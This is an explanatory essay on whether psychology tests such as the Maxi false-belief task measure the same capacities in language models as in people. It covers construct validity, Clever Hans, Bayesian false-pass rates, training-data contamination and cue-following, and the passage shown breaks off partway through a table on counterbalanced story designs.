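# Why a task that tests a human capacity may not test the same capacity in a language model

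## What it takes for a task to test a capacity

Psychologists cannot directly observe an ability such as reasoning about what other people believe. They set a task that calls for the ability and infer from a good score that the person has it. Researchers now give many of the same tasks to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the leading models often score as well as people do. The measurement question is whether the same score supports the same conclusion in both cases. Much of the argument concerns theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want or know, and especially one kind of test, the false-belief task.

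The best-known version of the false-belief task dates from 1983. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter then asks a child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. Five-year-olds usually say the cupboard. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pool 178 studies of such tasks in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. They take this answer as evidence that the child knows Maxi's actions depend on his beliefs and not simply on where the chocolate is. Maxi's belief has to be false for the task to work, because if the chocolate had stayed in the cupboard, a child could answer correctly just by saying where it was.

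Younger children tend to name the chocolate's location, a mistake they make more often than they would by guessing. In the pooled data, half the answers are correct at about 44 months, children do reliably better than chance from 48 months, and about three quarters of answers are correct at 56 months. Leslie (1994), discussing a near-identical story in which Ann moves Sally's marble, states the usual conclusion that by about age four, children understand the story by attributing a false belief to Sally.

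A language model given the Maxi story can also answer that Maxi will look in the cupboard. Its answer earns the same mark as the child's, but what produced it is much less clear. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, list three possible explanations: machinery specialised for reasoning about minds, memory of how such stories usually go, and general-purpose computation not specific to minds.

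### Capacity, performance and construct

A capacity, which many authors call competence, is what a system can do under suitable conditions. Performance is how well the system does on a task on a given occasion. A child may understand Maxi's mistake and still fail because she has forgotten where the chocolate started, so experimenters usually also ask where Maxi put it and where it is now. A subject without the capacity may also reach the right answer by some other means. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) point out that sceptics about language models mostly appeal to success without the capacity, although failure despite having it is just as possible.

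A test's construct is what the test is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance" in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the article that made the idea standard. Their definition assumes that the test-takers are people. A construct can be a capacity, such as reasoning about beliefs, or a trait, such as proneness to anxiety. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct, for a given population.

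That definition depends on both how the scores are interpreted and who takes the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who uses the test only to predict sweating needs no evidence beyond that correlation. But if someone proposes that the test measures proneness to anxiety, others can reasonably ask whether it measures academic ambition instead, and want other kinds of evidence. Cronbach and Meehl write that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," since the same scores can support some inferences and not others.

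The testing theorist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that scores depend on the items, the people responding and the setting, so research is needed to find out whether a score keeps its meaning from one group to another. He describes two ways the meaning can change. A test of subject knowledge that demands a lot of reading gives poor readers scores that are too low, which is a case of "construct-irrelevant difficulty". The opposite, "construct-irrelevant easiness", occurs when stray clues give the answer away or when some of those tested already know the material. For example, the same sheet music that tests sight-reading in a pianist who has never seen it tests something else in a pianist who has practised it for years.

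Whether the false-belief task is valid depends on who takes it and what it is meant to measure. Millière and Buckner argue that a test validated on people rests on background assumptions about how people think, so a high score from a language model may not be adequate evidence that the model has the capacity. They add that psychologists have separate grounds for positing theory of mind in humans, since it emerges early, is specific to agents, and can vary independently of general intelligence. Interpreting a model's score the same way may require comparable evidence about models.

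Developers of tests for models often offer no evidence of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles presenting benchmarks, the standard sets of items on which researchers compare models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered such evidence, even though the review counted authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. Developers took items from human exams and other existing sources for 38.2% of the benchmarks. Such items may already have been validated, but for people rather than models.

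### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a typical system splitting "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, the software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

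The probabilities come from training, which starts with a very large collection of text and one objective. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, writes the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible in this way:

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is a token in the training text, the k tokens before it are the context on which the model bases its prediction, and Θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The sum grows when the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Suppose the training text contains the Maxi story. A model could raise the probability of "cupboard" where it comes next by storing the passage, by picking up a pattern common to many such stories, or by keeping track of what Maxi saw. The same rise in probability would increase the sum by the same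 amount in each case, so we can't tell from the objective which of these a trained model uses.

After this stage, developers fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and suitable responses, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have continued with more questions. They then commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. The ratings may come from people or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they reply.

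An experimenter can get a model's answer in two ways. One is to ask where Maxi will look and score the text that the model generates. The other is to supply the unfinished sentence "Maxi will look for his chocolate in the" and take as the answer whichever next word the model gives the higher probability, "cupboard" or "drawer". The two methods can give different results. In an experiment described by Van Duijn and colleagues, researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and also measured the probabilities that the models gave to those sentences. A model's stated judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Rewording a question can also change the answer. A report that a model passed therefore means little unless it specifies how the experimenters asked the question and read the answer.

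Language models are often trained on trillions of tokens of text, far more language than a child hears. The figure for SmolLM3, an openly documented model, is 11.2 trillion. According to van Duijn and colleagues, models need several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more language than children do before they begin to succeed at theory-of-mind tasks. Children also learn from shared attention, pretend play and conversations about what people want and think, while a model learns to solve these tasks almost entirely from text. That text includes a lot of fiction that depends on a character being mistaken, such as Little Red Riding Hood, who does not know that the wolf is in her grandmother's bed. It very probably also includes the published false-belief tasks. Millière and Buckner think there is hardly any doubt of this even for GPT-3, a model from 2020.

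Telling and understanding stories helps children develop theory of mind, so a model's exposure to stories is not in itself a reason to discount its success. But a model may also have been trained on developmental psychology papers that describe these tests, which a five-year-old has not read.

### The inference in four steps

Kane's approach to validating the use of a test, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, is to write out the inferences and assumptions that lead from responses to conclusions and then judge how plausible each one is. For the Maxi story, the argument is as follows.

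1. The subject answers correctly.
2. For a subject of this kind, no other route to the correct answer is likely.
3. Therefore the subject has the capacity to reason about false beliefs.
4. Therefore the subject will also succeed on other tasks that need this capacity.

Researchers seldom state the assumption that a subject could not pass the task by other routes. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a shorthand that equates passing the task with attributing false beliefs, and attributing false beliefs with having a theory of mind. The shorthand leaves the assumption out. This may do little harm with children, because psychologists have spent decades examining the assumption, but with a language model it is the part of the argument that most needs defending.

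Van Duijn and colleagues report that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, so anyone who doubts that the models have the capacity usually has to challenge a later step in the argument. The most obvious is the assumption that no other route to success is likely. A model could easily answer correctly because it remembers the test or knows its plot, which would be a far-fetched explanation of a preschooler's answer. Doubt about this assumption weakens the conclusion that the model has the capacity. The conclusion is also ambiguous because, as Hu and colleagues observe, researchers who say that a model "has" theory of mind may mean that it gives the answers people give, or that it reaches them by the same kind of computation.

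The last step, from the capacity to success elsewhere, makes a test worth giving. For children, there is good evidence for this step over a limited range. Wellman and colleagues found that it made no significant difference whether the question was where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say. It also made no significant difference whether the story involved a moved object or a box with unexpected contents, or whether the protagonist was a real person, a puppet or a drawing. These are all variations on one task, so the finding is weaker evidence of how a child will cope with a quarrel in the playground. For models, even the limited range is in question, since several studies have found that small changes to a story turn right answers into wrong ones.

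When a model passes the original story but fails a new version, the failure doesn't show which part of the argument is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl warn that when a prediction fails, any step in the reasoning behind it may be at fault. The model may have passed the original story without using the capacity, or it may have the capacity but fail the new version because of an extra demand.

### A missing capacity and an uninformative test

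Much of this debate confuses the claim that language models lack the capacity with the claim that this test cannot establish whether they have it. If a model could plausibly have passed the test without reasoning about beliefs, then its success is no longer a reason to believe that it reasons about them, but that possibility is not evidence that it doesn't.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman made a stronger claim than Millière and Buckner's point about validity. He wrote, in a passage that Keller and Eisenmann quote, that what the models of 2023 contain is "probably not Theory-of-Mind". The two claims need different support. To show that a test is uninformative, it is enough to show that subjects of this kind could well pass it without the capacity. Showing that the capacity is missing requires evidence about the model itself, such as a pattern of failures that nothing else explains well, or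 an account of how it produces its answers.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and sees whether the subject, looking in a mirror, reaches for its own forehead. Suppose an engineer builds a robot with a single rule, which is to raise an arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. The robot passes the test, but this shows neither that it recognises its reflection nor that the test is invalid for people. The test may still be sound for children, even though the robot can pass it just by following its rule.

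We know from the robot's rule, not from its test result, that it lacks self-recognition. A language model's rules emerged in training instead of being written by a person, so finding out what they are takes further research. The engineer's dilemma still has a real counterpart. According to Hu and colleagues, Michal Kosinski concluded from GPT-4's results on false-belief stories that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models or the classic tasks do not measure it in humans. If a test is valid only for a particular interpretation of its results in a particular population, a third possibility is that the tasks measure theory of mind in children, but a model's success on them leaves open whether the model has it.

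## How psychologists rule out other ways of passing a test

Psychologists who infer a capacity from a good score have to show that the subject was unlikely to have passed in another way. They usually list the other plausible explanations for the success and test them one at a time. For each explanation, they look for a condition in which it predicts different behaviour from the capacity, then run the test in that condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, a survey of research on animal minds, the philosopher Julian Reiss holds that support for a hypothesis depends on how many alternatives researchers have eliminated and how compelling those alternatives were. Because nobody can list every alternative, the method can provide stronger or weaker evidence for a capacity but can't prove that the subject has it.

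### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a German horse whose owner, Mr von Osten, had trained him to answer questions by tapping a hoof. By 1904 Hans was famous for doing arithmetic, reading and recognising musical notes. Many people suspected that von Osten was secretly signalling the answers. But Hans could also perform when von Osten was away, and an official inquiry that year concluded that the horse's abilities were genuine, as the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the write-up of a 2025 lecture. Still, anyone who questioned Hans might have been giving him the answer without realising it.

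The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reasoned that if the horse Hans could read and calculate, it should not matter whether the questioner knew the answer. *Clever Hans* describes how Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals on them, sometimes so that no person present could see the card. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 tests when the questioner did not. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 when they repeated each sum with a questioner who knew the answer.

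Hans evidently depended on the people around him, but Pfungst still had to find out how. He fitted the horse with large blinders and tested him with the questioner in view and out of view. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he couldn't. He wore the blinders in both cases, so his failures could not be due to discomfort from them.

An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how a control that only partly blocks a cue can mislead. Hans strained to look round the blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests the observers could not tell whether he had succeeded. He answered 72% of these doubtful tests correctly. Von Osten counted such cases as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner. Adding them to the 25 tests in which he clearly could not gives a success rate of about 53%, which would suggest that he managed quite well without visual cues.

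Pfungst eventually noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and that this cued Hans to start tapping. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made these movements deliberately. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the horse had tapped 14 times, Hans answered 14. The horse's errors also fitted this explanation. An answer that was off by one, which looked like a counting mistake, could come from a jerk that was slightly early or late.

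### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the reasoning behind these controls exact. It is easiest to state in terms of odds, which here means the probability that a subject has the capacity divided by the probability that it does not:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | capacity) / P(pass | no capacity)

The prior odds are the odds before anyone sees the result, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(pass | capacity) is the probability that a subject with the capacity passes. P(pass | no capacity) is the probability that a subject without it passes anyway, which is called the false-pass rate. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. If the ratio is 1, a pass doesn't change the odds.

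How strongly a pass supports the conclusion that a subject has the capacity depends on the false-pass rate, which is the chance that a subject without the capacity passes anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a subject is equally likely to have the capacity or lack it, and that a subject with the capacity passes 90% of the time. If the false-pass rate is 10%, the likelihood ratio is 90%/10% = 9, and a pass raises the probability that the subject has the capacity from 50% to 90%. If the false-pass rate is 75%, the ratio is 1.2, and the same answer raises the probability only to 55%.

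A control that subjects can't pass by using the shortcut can make the evidence strong again. Suppose that, among subjects who have passed the original test, 90% of those with the capacity also pass the control, compared with 10% of those without it. Passing the control multiplies the odds that a subject has the capacity by a further 9, so the combined ratio is 1.2 × 9 = 10.8 and the probability rises from 0.55 to 0.92. Failing the control multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.9, and the probability drops to about 0.12.

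Adding more items may not help. If the same shortcut solves a second item, subjects who passed the first without the capacity will probably pass the second too, so the ratio for the second item is close to 1 and the probability stays near 0.55. Hans's public performances had this problem. A horse that could do arithmetic and one that could read people's head movements would both have answered nearly every question correctly, however many the audience asked.

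The false-pass rate combines all the routes that a subject without the capacity might take:

P(pass | no capacity) = Σᵣ P(r | no capacity) × P(pass | r)

Here r stands for a route, such as guessing or following a cue. A route adds more to the sum the more likely such a subject is to take it and the more likely it is to lead to a pass. Researchers who overlook a route leave it out of the sum, so they may think a pass is stronger evidence than it is.

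### Helpers and hinderers

A well-known experiment with infants shows how long a rival explanation can go unnoticed. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) reported that babies of 6 and 10 months prefer characters who help others. The babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes, the climber, try and fail to get up a hill. In some scenes a helper pushed the climber to the top, and in others a hinderer pushed it back down. When an experimenter then offered the babies the helper and the hinderer, most reached for the helper.

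The researchers had already considered one alternative, that babies simply like upward movement. They replaced the climber with an eyeless block that never moved by itself, so there was nobody to help. Babies chose the character that pushed the block up as often as the one that pushed it down.

Five years later, Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, pointed out another difference between the scenes. The climber bounced up and down after the helper got it to the top, but not after the hinderer pushed it down. Perhaps the babies liked the bouncing and chose whichever character they associated with it. Scarf and colleagues also suspected that babies disliked seeing the characters collide. In a version with no bounce, 7 of 8 babies preferred a neutral character that had not touched the climber over the helper. The researchers then moved the bounce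 to the hinderer's scenes, or put it in both.

Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that Scarf and colleagues' films had introduced a new problem. The original climber's eyes always pointed uphill. In their films the pupils were loose and often rolled to point downhill, so the babies may not have realised that the climber wanted to reach the top. Hamlin made new films that separated the direction of the climber's gaze from the bouncing. The top three rows of the table below are Scarf and colleagues' conditions and the bottom two are Hamlin's, with each side's stated predictions.

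| What the babies saw | Prediction if they judge helpfulness | Prediction if they like bouncing | Babies who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce after helping | Helper | Helper | 12 of 16 |
| Bounce after hindering | Helper | Hinderer | 4 of 16 |
| Bounce after both | Helper | No preference | 8 of 16 |
| No bounce, gaze fixed uphill | Helper | No preference | 19 of 25 |
| Bounce after helping, gaze not fixed | No preference | Helper | 12 of 25 |

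The top row repeats the original design and cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict the same choice. The results of Scarf and colleagues' other two conditions support the bouncing explanation, while the results of Hamlin's two support the helpfulness explanation. Hamlin also showed new babies Scarf and colleagues' film of the original design. The climber in that film bounced after being helped, but only 9 of 24 babies chose the helper, compared with 20 of 24 with the 2007 films.

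Later attempts to repeat the original finding put both explanations in doubt, because most babies may not have the preference they were meant to explain. Schlingloff and colleagues (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, ran a version with Hamlin's advice, and exactly half of 32 infants chose the helper. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), 37 laboratories together found no significant difference between choices of helper and hinderer, as Mitchell reports. Hamlin's laboratory found the preference more than once, so its results are unlikely to be luck alone, but something particular to its films or procedure might have affected them.

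Mitchell chose this case to illustrate the habit of continually devising new controls for one's own and other researchers' results, which she finds common in psychology and rare in AI research. The helper studies also suggest that a few years without a convincing rival explanation is weak evidence that none exists, especially when researchers have only recently begun to test that kind of subject.

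### What keeps false passes rare in people

Psychologists can leave many other ways of passing a test unchecked because what they know about people makes those ways unlikely. For example, experimenters who tell a five-year-old the Maxi story do not check whether the child has read the article it comes from. This knowledge keeps their estimate of the false-pass rate low, but much of it does not apply to language models. Mitchell warns that tests designed for people often rely on assumptions that do not hold for AI systems, which can memorise answers, adapt memorised answers to similar questions or exploit accidental patterns in a test.

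One assumption is that children are unlikely to reach the adult answer by an entirely different route. They have the same kind of brain as adults, who reason about beliefs all the time, and they are growing up to be such adults. Researchers who study animals can sometimes argue in a similar way from common ancestry. The philosopher Paul Griffiths, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that it takes more to show that two species evolved a cognitive trait separately than to show that they inherited it from a common ancestor. A language model has no ancestor in common with people and no childhood. It does learn from text by people who reason about beliefs, which might lead it to develop something similar, but researchers would need to find evidence of that in the model itself.

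A preschooler can remember only a limited number of stories, and probably couldn't answer questions about a new one by finding a close match among them. But a language model has trained on so much text that a story new to the experimenter may still resemble many stories in it. To show that the model is unlikely to be relying on recall, researchers need test items with no close match in the training text, or other evidence that the model isn't using one.

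Psychologists also assume that the people they test have seen little of the test itself. This differs from an assumption about memory, because even someone with a perfect memory could not recall a test they had never seen. The assumption is usually safe for a young child, but checking it for a model requires searching the training data, which outsiders often cannot inspect, or using items written after the training ended. The check may need repeating for each new model, because those items may be in the next model's training data.

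Without this kind of support, the false-pass rate for a model is unknown, though not necessarily high. With the illustrative numbers above, a rate known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.75 puts the probability that the model has the capacity between 0.55 and 0.90.

### Which explanation should be the default

People who agree about the strength of the evidence can still reach different conclusions if they start from different prior odds. If the likelihood ratio is 9, someone who began with even odds that the capacity is present ends with a probability of 0.90, while someone who began with odds of 9 to 1 against it ends with 0.50. Researchers who study animal minds have argued for over a century about what the prior odds should be.

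Morgan's canon, named after the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, is the sceptical principle that when several explanations of an animal's behaviour are plausible, psychologists should prefer the one that appeals to "lower" mental faculties. The lower explanation is often associative learning, in which an animal learns to link one event with another, as Pavlov's dogs linked the sound of a bell with food.

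Many philosophers now reject Morgan's canon as a general rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Elliott Sober argues that preferring simple explanations makes sense only given background assumptions about the particular problem. Different kinds of simplicity can also conflict. Associative learning may be the simpler account of what happens in a chimpanzee's head, but if chimpanzees and humans behave alike, the simpler evolutionary account may be that both inherited the same mechanism from their common ancestor. Researchers who follow the canon to avoid crediting animals with too much are also more likely to overlook capacities that animals do have.

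Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss object to treating the sceptical explanation as a "null hypothesis", which stands until someone refutes it. They say sceptics must explain why theirs is the right null. In statistics, the null hypothesis has its special position because the design of the experiment lets researchers calculate how often chance variation would produce a difference as large as the one they observed. Nobody can make that calculation for the hypothesis that an animal used associative learning. Someone who prefers that explanation needs a reason, such as independent evidence that the animal learns in this way.

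Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich point out that Morgan rejected simplicity as a criterion for his canon. He thought that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and are therefore rarer in nature. On this reading, the canon is a claim about prior odds, which evidence can support or undermine. Irina Mikhalevich sees a danger of circularity, because if researchers choose associative learning whenever it and a higher faculty both fit the data, it will look more widespread than it is. The evolutionary defence has little force for language models, since they did not evolve. Sceptics need another reason to start with low odds that a model has a higher faculty, perhaps one based on what they know about training.

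Intuition is also a biased starting point. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk suggest that most researchers and the public are comfortable assuming that chimpanzees have a theory of mind because everyday human psychology treats certain behaviour as a sign of one. People could easily make the same assumption about a fluent chatbot. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed a fairer rule, which Scarf and colleagues adopted for their infant experiments: "No hypothesis should be considered guilty until proven innocent". Spelke also asked researchers who explain infants' behaviour by sensory or motor processes to provide evidence for those processes, just as their opponents must for richer explanations.

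### The logical problem

Some sceptics doubt that the usual experiments could ever show that animals reason about minds, or "mindread". Suppose a chimpanzee avoids food that a dominant rival can see and takes food hidden behind a barrier. It may understand what the rival sees, or it may follow a rule about observable facts, such as avoiding food in a rival's line of gaze. Even a chimpanzee that understands seeing has to work out what its rival sees from cues like line of gaze, so a rule linking those cues directly to actions would produce the same behaviour. Daniel Povinelli and colleagues have pressed this "logical problem", arguing that for any result that mindreading explains, someone can construct a behaviour-reading account that explains it too.

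Halina (2015), in *There is no special problem of mindreading in nonhuman animals*, replies that this is a version of a general sceptical puzzle, the theoretician's dilemma. Scientists introduce unobservable things such as electrons to connect one set of observations with another, and a sceptic can always propose keeping the connections and dropping the electrons. Physicists can have evidence for electrons without defeating that sceptic, and Halina argues that the same is true of comparative psychologists and mindreading. Psychologists can test whether an animal responds to what others see in a wide variety of circumstances, chosen so that no single observable cue is present in all of them. In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (2015), Halina argues more generally that the mere availability of another explanation does not take away the evidence for mindreading.

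An animal that follows a behaviour rule made to fit a result is certain to produce that result. But the rule adds to the false-pass rate, the chance that an animal without the capacity passes the test, only in proportion to how likely such an animal is to have the rule. If that chance is 1 in 100, the rule adds 0.01 to the rate. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call object that the behaviour-reading account of chimpanzees needs a new rule for each experiment, whereas theory of mind explains all the results together. If three experiments each need their own rule, and an animal has a 1 in 10 chance of having each one independently, its chance of having all three is 1 in 1,000.

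Sceptics can best reply that the rules are not so improbable. Sara Shettleworth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thinks that chimpanzees may succeed by following rules about social life, some inborn and some learned, and a social animal might well have many such rules. Robert Lurz and Carla Krachun look for experiments that could separate the two accounts, using objects that look to another animal like something else. A mindreader could predict what the other animal will do from how the object appears to it, while a behaviour-reader could use only facts about the object and the other animal's behaviour. Researchers also disagree about the state of the field. Halina describes a consensus among comparative psychologists that animals are capable of some forms of mindreading, while Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, writes that the research programme seems to be in trouble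 and that many former enthusiasts have become sceptics.

A sceptic about language models can do the same by attributing every success to some pattern in the training text. Unless the sceptic says which pattern, this explanation is compatible with any result, so it predicts nothing in particular. Scarf and colleagues did better with the infants because they named the bounce and predicted what would happen when they moved it. But the sceptic about models has an advantage over the sceptic about chimpanzees. There is independent reason to think that published tests are in a model's training data, so the suggestion that the model was trained on the test does not have to be invented to explain away a good score.

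## Ways a language model can pass without the capacity

A language model could pass a test without the capacity being tested in several ways, and each leads to different mistakes. It could recall a published test item along with its answer. It could recognise a familiar kind of problem and give the usual answer. It could follow a cue in the wording, such as the order in which a story mentions two places. Or it could answer from associations with part of the problem, without using the part that the test is about. A model may also do one of these things on some items and use the capacity on others.

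### Recalling the test

If a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination, the model can answer from memory. The more often a passage appears in the data, the more likely the model is to memorize it. A model that relied on recall alone would do well on published items but no better than chance on new ones.

*Hubble* (2025) trained a set of models to study memorisation, planting test items in their training data. Some items came from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a word in a sentence refers to. It uses pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. Training on one sentence of a pair did not help the models with the other. Memorising an item can therefore raise a model's score on that item without making it better at the task.

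Millière and Buckner point out that even researchers who can search the training data may overlook contamination, because a search for matching text easily misses paraphrased items. Outsiders often cannot search the data, so they have to test whether a model knows an item's wording. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) did this with four popular questionnaires on personality, values and morals. They removed the most informative word from each item and asked 21 models to restore it. GPT-5 restored 79% of the words, and the average model restored 39%.

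Some of those words are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence. In a harder task, the researchers gave the models only the questionnaire's name and the item's number and asked for the item. The average model's attempt was no closer in meaning to the real item than a general description of the trait was (a similarity of 0.31 against 0.32), though GPT-5 reached 0.56. So GPT-5 very probably remembers much of these questionnaires, but the evidence that many other models do is weaker.

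*CresOWLve* (2026), a benchmark of creative problem-solving, checked whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen some of the questions in training. Its developers took 580 questions that the model had answered correctly in Russian but not in English, made three copies of each with a few words changed, and tested whether the model could pick out the original. Because a model may favour the first or last option, they also ran a version without the original to measure that bias. They concluded that the model had probably seen the questions before.

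Rewording a question can also reveal that a model recalled the answer instead of working it out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that most of the six models it tested became less accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, as the wording moved further from the original. In law and ethics, accuracy fell by an average of 20 percentage points when the questions referred to their subject only indirectly. But indirect wording may make a question harder for anyone, so memory may not account for the whole drop.

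Whether a model can recite a test problem doesn't show whether it remembered the answer or worked it out. *CogGym* (2026), a project that compares models with people on published psychology experiments, asked models to name the paper each experiment came from. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gave the exact title 0.11% of the time, and proprietary models 3.26%. How close a model came to the right title did not seem to affect how well its answers matched people's. This is evidence against models matching human results by recognising the paper, but a model could know a problem well without knowing which paper it came from.

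In one study, naming the experiment in the prompt changed a model's behaviour. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave models a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which the rest of a group all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. About a third of people go along with the group. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never did so when the prompt presented the task as routine, but conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment. With strings of invented symbols in place of lines, the figure was 39.2%. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, even with the label. Bose notes that the name may have worked as an instruction to conform. Conformity is a bias, not a capacity, but a prompt that reveals what the experimenter expects could also change a model's answers on a test of reasoning.

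New test items are the best protection against a model recalling answers from its training data. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-4 did much worse on programming-contest problems missing from its training data than its published results suggested. Keller and Eisenmann recount that Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know his hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 still solved about as many as six-year-olds do. GPT-4 could not have memorised those stories, but they had the same plot as the published ones. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on arguments against attributing minds to language models, suggests that minor variations on a task in the training data might reasonably count as contamination too. How different an item must be to count as new depends on how far a model can adapt what it remembers.

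### Recognising the kind of problem

Popular puzzles appear online in many versions, usually with the same solution. A model can predict such text better if it learns which solution goes with which kind of puzzle. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval", according to Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. A model that works this way will solve new puzzles as long as the usual solution fits. If someone changes a fact so that the usual solution no longer fits, the model will tend to give it anyway. That mistake is better evidence of retrieval than a lower score, which could have many causes.

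The cognitive reflection test consists of short problems whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) used versions with new objects and numbers. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the processor costs $40 more than the cooker. GPT-3 gave the obvious answer of $160 for the cooker, but the correct answer is $80. GPT-4 no longer made this kind of mistake, and it could not have been reciting the answers because the problems were new.

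*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) also changed the structure of the problems. In one type of problem, several workers share a job, so the amount they produce depends on how many there are. In the changed version, they walk somewhere together, and the distance is the same however many people go. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 33.3%. It had apparently learned a method for this type of problem that worked beyond the published examples, but it often used the method where it didn't apply.

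In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in a similar way. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each item ten times, and 100 adults answered six items each.

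| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to the altered riddles, the models responded as if the trick were still there. The riddles still included a question about how the events were possible, which hints at a trick, but people given the same wording mostly answered literally.

Fascendini and colleagues also measured memorisation directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. We would expect this pattern if the model was retrieving the original riddle's answer. If the memorised riddles were just easier, we would expect the model to do better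 on both versions.

A model might also treat the change in an altered problem as a typing error and answer the question the person apparently meant to ask. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested this explanation. The researchers subtly altered 158 school-level problems, and models' scores often fell by more than half. They then told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and should be answered exactly as written. Scores on the altered problems then rose a little, but most of the drop remained, and scores on the original problems generally went down.

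A model that passes an altered item may still lack the capacity. Fascendini and colleagues published all 60 of their items, so a later model may have been trained on the altered riddles too.

### Following cues in the wording

Test items often share features that have nothing to do with the capacity being tested. False-belief stories usually follow the order of events, so they mention the original location before the new one. A model trained on many such stories could learn to name whichever location comes first. It would then answer correctly on any new story in which the original location comes first and the character's belief is false.

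Researchers can detect this by counterbalancing, which means varying a feature so that it no longer goes with the right answer. A story can mention the drawer first by opening with "The kitchen has a drawer and a cupboard." It can give Maxi a true belief by having him stay and watch his mother move the chocolate from the cupboard to the drawer. Using neither change, either one, or both gives four kinds of story. The right answer is the cupboard if Maxi is away and the drawer if he is watching. The table shows how four simple rules would do with equal numbers of each kind.

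| Rule | Away, cupboard first | Away, drawer first | Watching, cupboard first | Watching, drawer first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the location mentioned first | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 50% |
| Name the original location | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 50% |
| Name the present location | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | 50% |
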